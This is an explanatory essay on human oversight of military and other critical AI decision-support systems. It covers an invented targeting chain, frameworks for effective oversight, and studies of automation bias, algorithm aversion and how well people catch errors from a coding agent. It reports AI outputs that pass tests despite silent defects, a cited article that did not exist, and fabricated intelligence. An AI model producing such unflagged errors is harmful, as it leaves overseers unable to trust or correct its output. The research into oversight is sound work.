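# Human oversight of military and other critical AI systems when subordinates cannot question or override them

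## What does it mean to oversee an AI system, and what part do subordinates play?

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by at least one person, usually someone with the authority to change the system's behavior or its effects. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this definition and takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. Armed forces, hospitals, insurers and government offices all use AI to recommend decisions, and they often assure the public that a person approves the result. That person, the overseer, is formally responsible for approving, rejecting or stopping what the system recommends or does. Subordinates are the analysts, clerks, nurses and operators who work under the overseer and supply the system's input, check its output or carry out its recommendations.

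On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, heard five witnesses on military AI. Its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists software that supports decisions alongside tools that pick targets by themselves. One witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not by itself show that anyone is in control, as reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The person who presses it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge what is on the screen.

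The Pentagon usually replies that people make the decisions. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Some Democrats were then asking whether AI had contributed to the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Hegseth and Mysyshyn can both be right, because a person can make every decision without having any real means of deciding otherwise.

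### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends a decision, such as a target, which a person then accepts or rejects. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic says it drew a red line at fully autonomous weapons. Yet War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped generate and rank targets in the war with Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that US forces use to combine intelligence and prepare targets. The article also explains why decision support is new. A fire-and-forget missile carries out a choice that a human has already made.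 Automated air defences can complete an engagement by themselves, but only within narrow limits that people set beforehand. Software that nominates targets produces the judgment itself, which a human then has to evaluate.

The two kinds of system can also operate in sequence. In the commentary *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the campaigner Hehir (2026) imagines a targeting recommendation based on an intelligence assessment that a model has partly made up. In this scenario, somebody approves the recommendation in seconds, and an autonomous drone swarm acts on it.

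Another distinction concerns the person. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. What separates them is the result of doing nothing: an inattentive person in the loop holds up the strike, and an inattentive person on the loop lets it through. (US policy avoids the choice, since the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead.)

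A high volume of targets erodes the difference between being in the loop and being on the loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds. Avengers does not fire anything, and humans still validate the targets. But 12,000 a week is about one every 50 seconds, day and night. Many people presumably share that work, so the figure doesn't measure how long each target gets, though it does show how quickly staff could start approving targets by habit. Someone who approves by habit is formally in the loop but effectively on it, because they would have to make an unusual effort to stop anything.

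More human involvement does not always make a system safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 fighter pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle better than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to "attempt to remain out of the loop" and to watch closely. Kahn thinks the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. The catapult example supports her view well, because involving a person helps only if that person can improve the outcome.

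### One target, from analyst to weapon operator

In this invented example, an army suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a river town holds rockets. Three weeks ago, a charity rented half of the building and began handing out food there. Real forces divide the work differently, so the powers of each person below are assumptions, though fairly ordinary ones.

An analyst watches drone video of the town. She sees people walk up to the warehouse in the morning and leave with sacks, which is odd for a rocket store. She can choose how to label what she sees and attach a note. She can also withhold her own entry, but that stops nothing else, because last year's records already list the warehouse as suspicious.

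A decision-support system then combines her labels with satellite images, intercepted calls and those old records. It identifies a rocket store with high confidence, suggests a bomb and estimates the civilian harm. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), AI now informs decisions of all three kinds, including the selection of targets, the type of force and the weight given to likely civilian harm. The software ignores free text, so the analyst's note has no effect on the result. No person works at this step, so she has nobody to argue with.

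The target officer sees the recommendation as one of sixty that day. He can forward it, send it back for more work or stop the nomination by dropping it. He could open the video, but he has no particular reason to check this one over the others. Before Maven, he might have had to. Lyngaas reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same job used to run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Those transfers were slow, but somebody presumably looked at the detection during each one.

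A legal adviser reads the file the officer forwards, which gives the type of target, the weapon and the estimated harm. She may ask questions and advise that the strike would be unlawful, but to stop it she has to persuade the commander.

The commander is the overseer. He sees a one-page summary with two colleagues' names already on it. He may approve, refuse or wait, and he can call off the strike until the weapon leaves the aircraft. He is the only person in the chain with that power, but he also has the least information about the warehouse.

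The weapon operator comes last, with coordinates and a time. In the final minute, a live camera shows him a queue at the door of the building. He may shift the moment of release a little, and he can hold fire if the weapon malfunctions. To hold fire for any other reason, he has to call back and ask, and he has forty seconds to do it.

This example is constructed to favor the argument, but no one in it is stupid or malicious. The two people who saw the civilians had no authority to stop the strike on that ground, and the man who had the authority never saw the civilians. An investigator who later asked whether a human had approved the target would be told, truthfully, that one had.

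### Noticing, raising, halting and reversing

Subordinates can take part in overseeing an AI system by noticing an error, raising it with someone, halting the action, or reversing the decision behind it. A workplace can permit some of these steps and block the rest. The steps also differ in how much information, authority, time and protection from punishment they require.

Noticing takes information and enough time to look at it. The analyst had both for her small part of the picture. The target officer could open the information with one click but had no time to look at it, which is much the same as not having it.

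Even a clerk with no power over the strike can raise an error. They need someone to tell and some confidence that speaking up won't get them into trouble. But raising an error is weak by itself, as the analyst's unread note shows. Challenging an output, in the sense that matters for oversight, means questioning it and getting an answer before anyone acts on it. That requires time for both the question and the reply, and someone who is obliged to reply.

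Halting requires authority and a working control, but it can require less knowledge than the original decision did. The weapon operator only needs to see that the picture on his screen does not match his order; he does not need to know what the warehouse is. Protecting him matters a great deal, though, because it is obvious who made the decision to halt. If the rockets were real and somebody fires them that evening, everyone will know that he held back.

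Reversing a decision means replacing it with another, which requires authority over the decision and enough facts to justify the alternative. A strike cannot be reversed after impact. Civilian institutions often have more time. An insurer can later pay a claim it wrongly refused, although the patient may already have gone months without treatment. Overriding a system means replacing, rejecting or stopping its output on one's own authority, so halting and reversing are both overrides when they don't require anyone else's permission.

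Two well-known cases from before the present kind of AI show how unevenly the powers to notice a problem, raise it and halt it are distributed. In March 1968, Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson saw from his helicopter that American soldiers were killing villagers at My Lai. War on the Rocks' *Military AI* (2025) recounts that he landed several times to help the villagers and challenged the orders of Lieutenant William Calley, who commanded the soldiers. Thompson partly halted the massacre, which would have been worse without him but still killed between 175 and 500 people.

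Stanislav Petrov's case was the opposite. In 1983 a Soviet computer system reported an apparent American missile launch, and Petrov, the officer on watch, believed the report was false and did not pass it to his superiors as an attack. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls him the person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. But Petrov was a subordinate, and he is remembered for deciding what to tell his superiors. Both men were right, but if the launch had been real, Petrov's judgment would have misled the people who relied on it.

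Even a mild penalty can discourage people from overriding a system. Sterz and colleagues observe that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they don't expect to have a good explanation to write down. The same duty to explain may also make people more attentive, and removing it altogether could lose that benefit.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight in terms of the overseer. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

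The first is causal power, which means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that an admissions officer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options" that only seem to give influence, such as a broken stop button or an intervention that the workplace ignores by default. The second is epistemic access, which means that the person knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about the risk and how to reduce it to be able to act. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Someone badly short of sleep may lack it, as may someone whose job is to watch a fleet of driverless cars in which nothing ever happens. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the person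 wants to reduce the risk. A hiring manager who must pick the strongest candidates and also police the fairness of the software may find that the two aims conflict.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, likewise ties responsibility to both causing an outcome and understanding the situation. It recommends that designers give overseers a meaningful choice wherever the aim is to prevent harm. If the commander in the warehouse case could not have known about the food queue, he was not morally responsible for averting that risk. He may well still be legally responsible, since US law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions. Because moral and legal responsibility can differ in this way,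 it makes sense that Sterz and colleagues warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

The commander has causal power, self-control and, we assume, good intentions, but he lacks the facts. The analyst has the decisive fact but no causal power. The operator also has the fact, but has little power and less than a minute to use it. Each of the four conditions holds for someone in the chain, but no one meets all four. By the definition, then, nobody oversees this strike effectively, which seems correct. The definition is much less helpful for fixing the problem. It concerns "an oversight person", in the singular, and Sterz and colleagues mention oversight by teams only in passing. They allow several people to share responsibility when each has the power, the knowledge and the self-control. The people in the warehouse case instead need a way to get what one person knows to another who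 has the power to act on it in time.

Later work has moved some way towards this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the same four conditions and adds ideas from the study of good jobs, such as work that people find meaningful and can master, but it still focuses on the individual at the interface. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) go further. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention, and expect both to spread across individuals, levels of a hierarchy and whole organisations. An operator who finds a risk he cannot deal with may flag it to another layer, such as the developers. They also warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

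That framework can accommodate the analyst, then, but it covers little about her position. Gaube and colleagues count willingness among the things a person needs in order to intervene, and explain it by tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility. They also list unclear escalation as a hazard. But they do not deal with rank or fear of punishment, which make raising a concern with a colonel different for an analyst than raising one with a fellow engineer is for an engineer.

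Psychology and safety research describe two errors that people can make even when they have the facts and the power to act. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by acting on its errors or by missing what it fails to flag. The target officer who forwards the warehouse because the score is high makes the first of these mistakes. Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is usually right, it is rational to spend one's attention elsewhere, and the habit strengthens when nothing bad follows. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. A commander who rejects every recommendation after one embarrassing mistake protects the food queue but also leaves real rockets in place.

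The authority gradient is the difference in rank or status that makes a junior person reluctant to contradict a senior one. It would exist in the warehouse chain even if the army had no computers. With the software, once the commander has approved a recommendation, an operator who objects is saying that both the commander and the software are wrong.

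## Do people defer to a machine's advice or resist it?

Automation bias and algorithm aversion have both contributed to deaths in air defence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification failed and three people died. Established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system had correctly identified as civilian, which *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats as a case of algorithm aversion.

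How an army should train its officers depends on which error is more common. Officers who defer too much should be taught to be suspicious of the software, but the same lessons would make officers who already resist good advice worse at their jobs.

### Flight simulators in the 1990s

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where researchers worried that crews would rely on automated warnings instead of reading their instruments. The best-known early experiment is in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Students using a simple flight simulation had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges, and to respond when a gauge reached a certain reading. Some worked alone, while others had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told the students with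 the aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

At a few points the researchers made the aid fail. Sometimes it stayed silent when a gauge called for a response. Students without an aid caught 97% of these events, and students with one caught 59%, although they had the same gauges on their screens. Missing something because the machine did not announce it is an error of omission. At other points the aid told the students to do something that the gauges contradicted, and about 65% of the time they did it. Acting on a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission. (Students without an aid received no such instructions, so there is no equivalent figure for them.)

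The omission result is striking because students with the aid had all the information the others had, plus the aid's advice, and still did worse. However, the participants were all students playing something close to a video game, with no risk of a real crash.

Errors of omission usually leave no record, whereas an investigator looking into an error of commission can find the bad recommendation and the name of the person who approved it. In the warehouse case from the previous section, the software's estimate of civilian harm left out the food queue. An officer who doesn't look for a queue because the estimate doesn't mention one has made an error of omission, but the file will look in order. The later military experiments nonetheless test commission, probably because it is much easier to show people bad advice and count who takes it than to count what they never looked for.

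### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to check

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. Arithmetic explains part of this difference.

Suppose that checking a recommendation properly takes two minutes. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an officer finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking, which feels like useful work. If one in 500 is wrong, he finds an error for every 17 hours of checking. The target officer in the warehouse case sees sixty recommendations a day, so he would meet a bad one about every eight days, and his other checks would find nothing and lengthen his queue. Checking is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *q* the chance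 that a check reveals the error, *L* the harm the error would do and *c* the time and effort the check takes. A better machine lowers *p*, but in targeting *L* is so large that checking would usually still be worthwhile. However, the officer has to do the work of every check, while most of the harm from an error would fall on other people.

Better software can therefore let more errors through. If a hypothetical system is wrong 5% of the time and a wary user catches 80% of the errors, ten bad recommendations in every thousand get past him. If the developers then cut the error rate to 2%, but the user relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors, fourteen get past him. A system that is wrong only once in 500 times avoids this problem, because it lets through just two errors per thousand even if nobody checks. But there is a range of error rates, low enough for users to relax but too high to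 leave the system unchecked, in which improving the software lets more errors through, and an army can't easily tell whether its system is in that range.

People can describe becoming less attentive once they trust an AI. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some users let their attention lapse deliberately to save effort. Others noticed the lapse only afterwards, as when one discovered that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

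### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn asked whether people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples are representative of all adults, except in Russia and China, where they cover only people in cities. They registered their hypotheses before running the experiment.

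Respondents used the taper of an aircraft's wing and the shapes of its wing tip and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised on five planes, with feedback, then judged ten more under time limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. After each answer they usually received a recommendation, supposedly from a member of their team, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied the adviser (an AI or a human analyst), its reputation (it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing) and, at random, whether the advice was right. Some rounds had no advice, as a control.

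Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because fairly junior personnel do it. The researchers saw no reason to think the public would do it differently.

The researchers expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as far as it deserves. Those who know a little would know enough to feel that they understand AI but not enough to know where it fails. This is a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of beginners to overrate their own competence. As expected, respondents with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's described competence.

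The experiment provides little evidence about real AI experts, even at the upper end of the curve. Its measure of background combined knowledge of AI with familiarity (hearing or reading about it) and experience (such as programming or using AI applications), and knowledge counted for only a fifth of the measure. Kahn and colleagues report that just 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered the quiz questions on AI correctly, so those at the top were mostly people with a lot of exposure to AI. The lower end is more useful for an army, since most of the clerks and officers who receive new software will have heard a good deal about AI without having studied it.

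### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who will become army officers. They emailed the 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, offering a bonus of 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 respondents to the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

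| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer when an AI advised them | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer when a human analyst advised them | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of easier AI rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
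| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Failed to follow correct AI advice (share of easier AI rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The paper's summary statistics put the overall rates of changing an answer about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the gap between the groups is similar.)

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public). After controlling for practice scores, attitudes to AI, background in AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following a wrong recommendation were still about 60% lower.

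The practice scores make this result harder to interpret. There were only two possible answers, so 52% is roughly what guessing would produce. A young person who is more or less guessing can reasonably change his mind when a system described as well tested disagrees with him. The advice was right only about half the time, but he could not have known that from the description of a "tested" adviser. The cadets had some skill at identifying the planes, so they could weigh the advice against their own judgment. In the regression, the practice score did not predict who followed bad advice, which counts against this explanation, but a score based on five planes is a crude measure of skill.

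Kahn and colleagues think that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, probably caused the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets differ from the comparison group in too many other ways. They are nearly all from one country, they chose to join the army and were selected for it, and they took the survey three years later, after AI chatbots had become part of student life.

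The cadets hardly distinguished between a human adviser and an AI, but they changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The young public did not react to this description at all, although people in the full nine-country sample, which included all ages and levels of education, did. Kahn and colleagues read the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, and they are right if the description of a system's testing is honest. But the cadets were relying on a description somebody else had written, and in this experiment it had no connection with whether the advice was correct. How well officers are protected by learning to trust tested systems depends on the quality of the testing, which a subordinate at a screen generally cannot check.

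The figures on aversion are harder to use. On their face, they show that cadets reject good advice as often as the public does, and that both groups do so far more often than they accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that a person who keeps his first answer may simply be confident in it. The totals also look too large for the analysis the paper describes, which was limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier planes each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds to include any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The reported total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592.

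So the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person. If they do, a cadet who identified a plane correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for automation bias do not have this problem, because they count only switches to a wrong answer. The claim that aversion is much more common than automation bias should therefore wait for a count that excludes rounds in which the AI and the person agreed.

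### Israeli soldiers and a replica of a targeting system

The largest military experiment came closer to the real decision. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting. They wanted to know whether decision-makers would defer more to intelligence from an AI, because it seems objective, or to intelligence from human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

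Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. The abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints, is a little more cautious and says that "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal and ethical writers have assumed such bias so often, with so little evidence, that the assumption may become conventional wisdom, though he also stresses that his is a single study with clear limitations.

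The complaint is fair, because people who argue that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever the machine proposes have mostly based their argument on evidence from cockpits and hospitals. But the Israeli result supports a narrower claim than "soldiers are not biased towards AI".

An officer who approves fewer strikes does not necessarily stop more of the mistaken ones. Suppose a system sends an officer 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound and 10 would hit civilians by mistake. An officer who dislikes software rejects 20 of them roughly at random, which on average stops 2 mistaken strikes and 18 sound ones. A colleague who examines the evidence rejects only 10, but 8 of those are mistaken. The colleague approves more strikes overall and still stops four times as many mistaken ones.

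Signal detection theory, the usual statistical account of such judgments, treats a person's readiness to say yes and their ability to tell good cases from bad ones as separate quantities. The standard measure of that ability is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of sound recommendations that the person approves, *F* is the share of mistaken ones that the person approves, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations of a normal curve. The officer who refuses at random approves 80% of both kinds, so his *d′* is zero. His colleague approves 98% of the sound recommendations and 20% of the mistaken ones, for a *d′* of about 2.9. Shereshevsky reports a gap in readiness to say yes, but oversight depends on *d′*.

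The result also only compares soldiers' trust in the AI with their trust in human analysts. They trusted the AI less, but they may still have trusted both too much. If a group approved 95% of the strikes an analyst recommended and 88% of those the software recommended, researchers would record aversion to the software, but approving 88% would not be a strict check. Judging whether people rely too much on a machine requires knowing how accurate it is. The cadet experiment used a simplified task involving planes, but the task had right answers, so excessive reliance could be identified.

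The effect of the added detail is ambiguous in the same way. Removing the aversion is a gain if detail helps an officer see that a sound strike is sound, but if it only makes recommendations more persuasive, officers will also be more likely to accept mistaken ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were simplistic or took a lot of effort to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

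Surveys also leave out the pressures and consequences of real duty. A participant who declines an imaginary strike doesn't have to justify the decision to a commander or explain the delay, which probably makes refusal look easier than it is. But no one dies if he approves carelessly, so participants may also be less careful than they would be on duty. These distortions work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

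The experiments also lack the tempo of real operations, which more clearly suggests that they understate deference. Shereshevsky himself illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. An operator reviewing the fortieth strike of the day is likely to give it less thought than a participant gives a strike in an experiment. Field evidence doesn't settle the question either, because it is disputed. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected combatants in Gaza, made decisions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues consider these reports probably wrong and think that Lavender's use reflected the confidence level its human commanders had chosen to accept.

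### Shooting decisions with and without labels

A smaller Australian study found neither bias nor aversion. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint, covering colleagues with a remotely operated weapon. In each of twelve short films, a stranger appeared and took out a weapon or something harmless, such as a phone, and the cadet could shoot or hold fire. Some films had text labels like those produced by vision AI (software that identifies objects in video), and some labels were wrong.

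With 54 cadets, the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed help, so they darkened and blurred it and tried again with 27 others. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, and the labels still made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that in simple scenes, where people trust their own eyes, both the fears and the hopes about vision AI may be premature.

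The cadets could not always judge correctly by eye. In one set of films, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera, and they often shot the person holding it. For clear footage with a wrong label on the screen, the researchers used a model to estimate the chance of a correct decision, which was 94% when the person held a rifle and 32% when the person held the camera. Labels were most likely to help in this set, but they had no significant effect here either.

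That result does not show that labels have no effect, because there were so few participants. In the blurred version of the same films, the estimated probability of a correct decision about the rifle was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. Among 27 people, that gap could be due to chance or to a real effect. Perhaps any label made the cadets look more carefully, or made them more willing to shoot.

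Even so, the study suggests that deference is more likely further up the chain of command. The gunner had a live view of the person in front of him. In the warehouse case, the weapon operator also has a live view, but the commander has a one-page summary. People who can look for themselves have a reason to ignore a label, and commanders further up usually lack that reason.

### Checking the work of current AI

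The military studies use simple pictures or short files. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether people catch mistakes in AI output that looks like what office workers now receive.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, the reading of long texts and the detection of deception. They compared the answers of over 420 people recruited online with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the main test set the model got 68.9% right, and the majority answer of several people got 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions. An overseer of this kind could improve on the model only on those questions, and they are hard to identify because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions its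 confidence did not indicate whether it was correct. With this model and these questions, an officer who used confidence scores to decide which recommendations to review would have been choosing more or less at random.

The researchers then took the questions the model was least sure about and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right. Their 5.3-point improvement on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

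Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, which is a slightly stronger claim than those two numbers support. If people had simply copied the model, their accuracy would have fallen on the questions it got wrong, and it did not. We would also expect a wrong suggestion to help less than a right one. The better evidence for overreliance is that people fixed on the first of the two suggested answers and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, they also took the suggestion as a shortcut instead of going through the text. So the help worked mainly by getting people to accept good answers, and it did little to help them catch wrong ones, which is an overseer's job. The participants were not experts, and specialists might do better on questions in their own field.

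Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at how checking fails. They gave 36 people who knew some Python six small programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code by itself. Participants had to run automatic tests before handing in their work. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the tests in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

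There were 71 usable attempts at tasks with a silent defect. In 65 of them, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 23 attempts the extra checking was generic, either running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether its code was correct. In 35 attempts, about half of the total, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those they looked at the evidence but failed to see what it meant, and in four more they saw the problem but failed to fix it. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, two of them without a targeted test.

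One of the tasks shows that a careful check can still miss an error. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again doesn't reveal the error, and neither does a careful test with a cancelled charge, though that is a sensible thing to try. A test with one charge and a refund of the same amount reveals it immediately, because the balance should be zero and isn't. To think of that test, one has to ask how this particular job could go wrong.

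Participants usually did not realize when they had missed the defect. In 34 of the 43 attempts where the defect survived and the participant gave a rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This difference does not prove that more time would have helped those who missed it, since finding and repairing a bug itself takes time. But the results suggest that a supervisor should not rely on a subordinate's report that he has checked the output and feels sure about it, because he may be honest about both and still be wrong.

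### When people defer and when they resist

The most consistent finding across the studies is that people rely on the machine when they can't judge the matter themselves. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Horowitz and Kahn found that the difficulty of the task changed people's reliance, and they cite earlier work in which people with little self-confidence kept relying on an AI that performed badly. The Australian cadets trusted what they saw and disregarded the labels. This behaviour is reasonable from each person's point of view, but it makes human checking weakest on the hard cases, where people most want it.

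Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people more than familiarity with AI does. The nine-country survey found that a little background in AI is associated with more automation bias, and among the 36 programmers, experience with AI agents made no difference to whether they caught the defects. The programmer study is small compared with the survey. Still, an army with limited training days might do better to teach soldiers to read drone video than to teach them how neural networks work.

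Recent experience also affects whether people defer, though perhaps not for long. Participants in the coding study who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed the next silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, but only six people contributed to that figure, so it is only suggestive. Horowitz and Kahn, however, cite research in which people kept distrusting a normally reliable system after it failed. The difference may depend on whether people can see the machine working again, since one success was apparently enough to restore trust in the coding study.

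High stakes make people more cautious. The Israeli soldiers were most averse to the AI when many civilians might die, and one of the programmers said he had not tried very hard because the tasks seemed unimportant. But caution does not necessarily make people more accurate, because knowing that a decision is grave makes them slower to approve it without helping them see which detail to check.

The evidence conflicts on whether people treat a machine's advice differently from a human's. The cadets barely distinguished between the two, but the Israeli soldiers did. The obvious difference is that the cadets were identifying aircraft, while the soldiers were deciding whether to kill. People may accept a machine's identification of an object much more readily than its advice on whom to bomb. If so, a system that presents its output as a series of dull, technical identifications might meet less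 resistance than one that recommends a strike, even if the identifications lead to the same strike.

This also suggests that the evidence for aversion and the evidence for automation bias conflict less than they seem to. The evidence for aversion comes mainly from people considering a few grave decisions with a system they have just met, while the evidence for automation bias comes largely from people monitoring routine output that is nearly always right. An officer could easily reject the software's recommendations at first and approve them without scrutiny a few months later. The military experiments were not designed to detect such a change. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes and the Australian sessions lasted about 20, hardly long enough for participants to grow bored with the system.

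## Does rank make people less likely to challenge a machine's output?

In a targeting chain, a superior has often endorsed the machine's advice before a subordinate sees it, which was not true in the experiments described so far. In the warehouse case, the commander's approval of the strike gives the weapon operator who sees a queue at the door a reason to doubt his own judgment, and makes it riskier for him to object.

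### What a commander's approval changes

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 40% chance that the software has picked the wrong building, and then learns that the commander has approved it. A commander who looks into each case might approve 95% of sound recommendations and 60% of mistaken ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a mistake given his approval is

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.30

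so the operator is right to worry a little less. But if the commander reads only the software's summary and approves nearly everything, his approval carries almost no information, and the operator's doubt should stay at 40%. From his seat, the operator usually can't tell which kind of approval he is looking at. If he mistakes a rubber stamp for a check, he counts the software's judgment twice, once from the screen and once from the commander.

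A commander's approval can discourage a subordinate from objecting even if it does not change his beliefs, because it can raise the penalty for being wrong. Let *p* be the chance he assigns to a mistake, *B* the value to him of stopping one, and *C* what he would suffer for holding up a sound strike. Objecting is worth it to him when *p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). If *C* is a quarter of *B* before the approval, he objects when his doubt is above 20%. If *C* equals *B* after the approval, because he would have to contradict the commander in front of others, he objects only when his doubt is above 50%. A subordinate with 40% doubt would therefore object before the approval but not after it.

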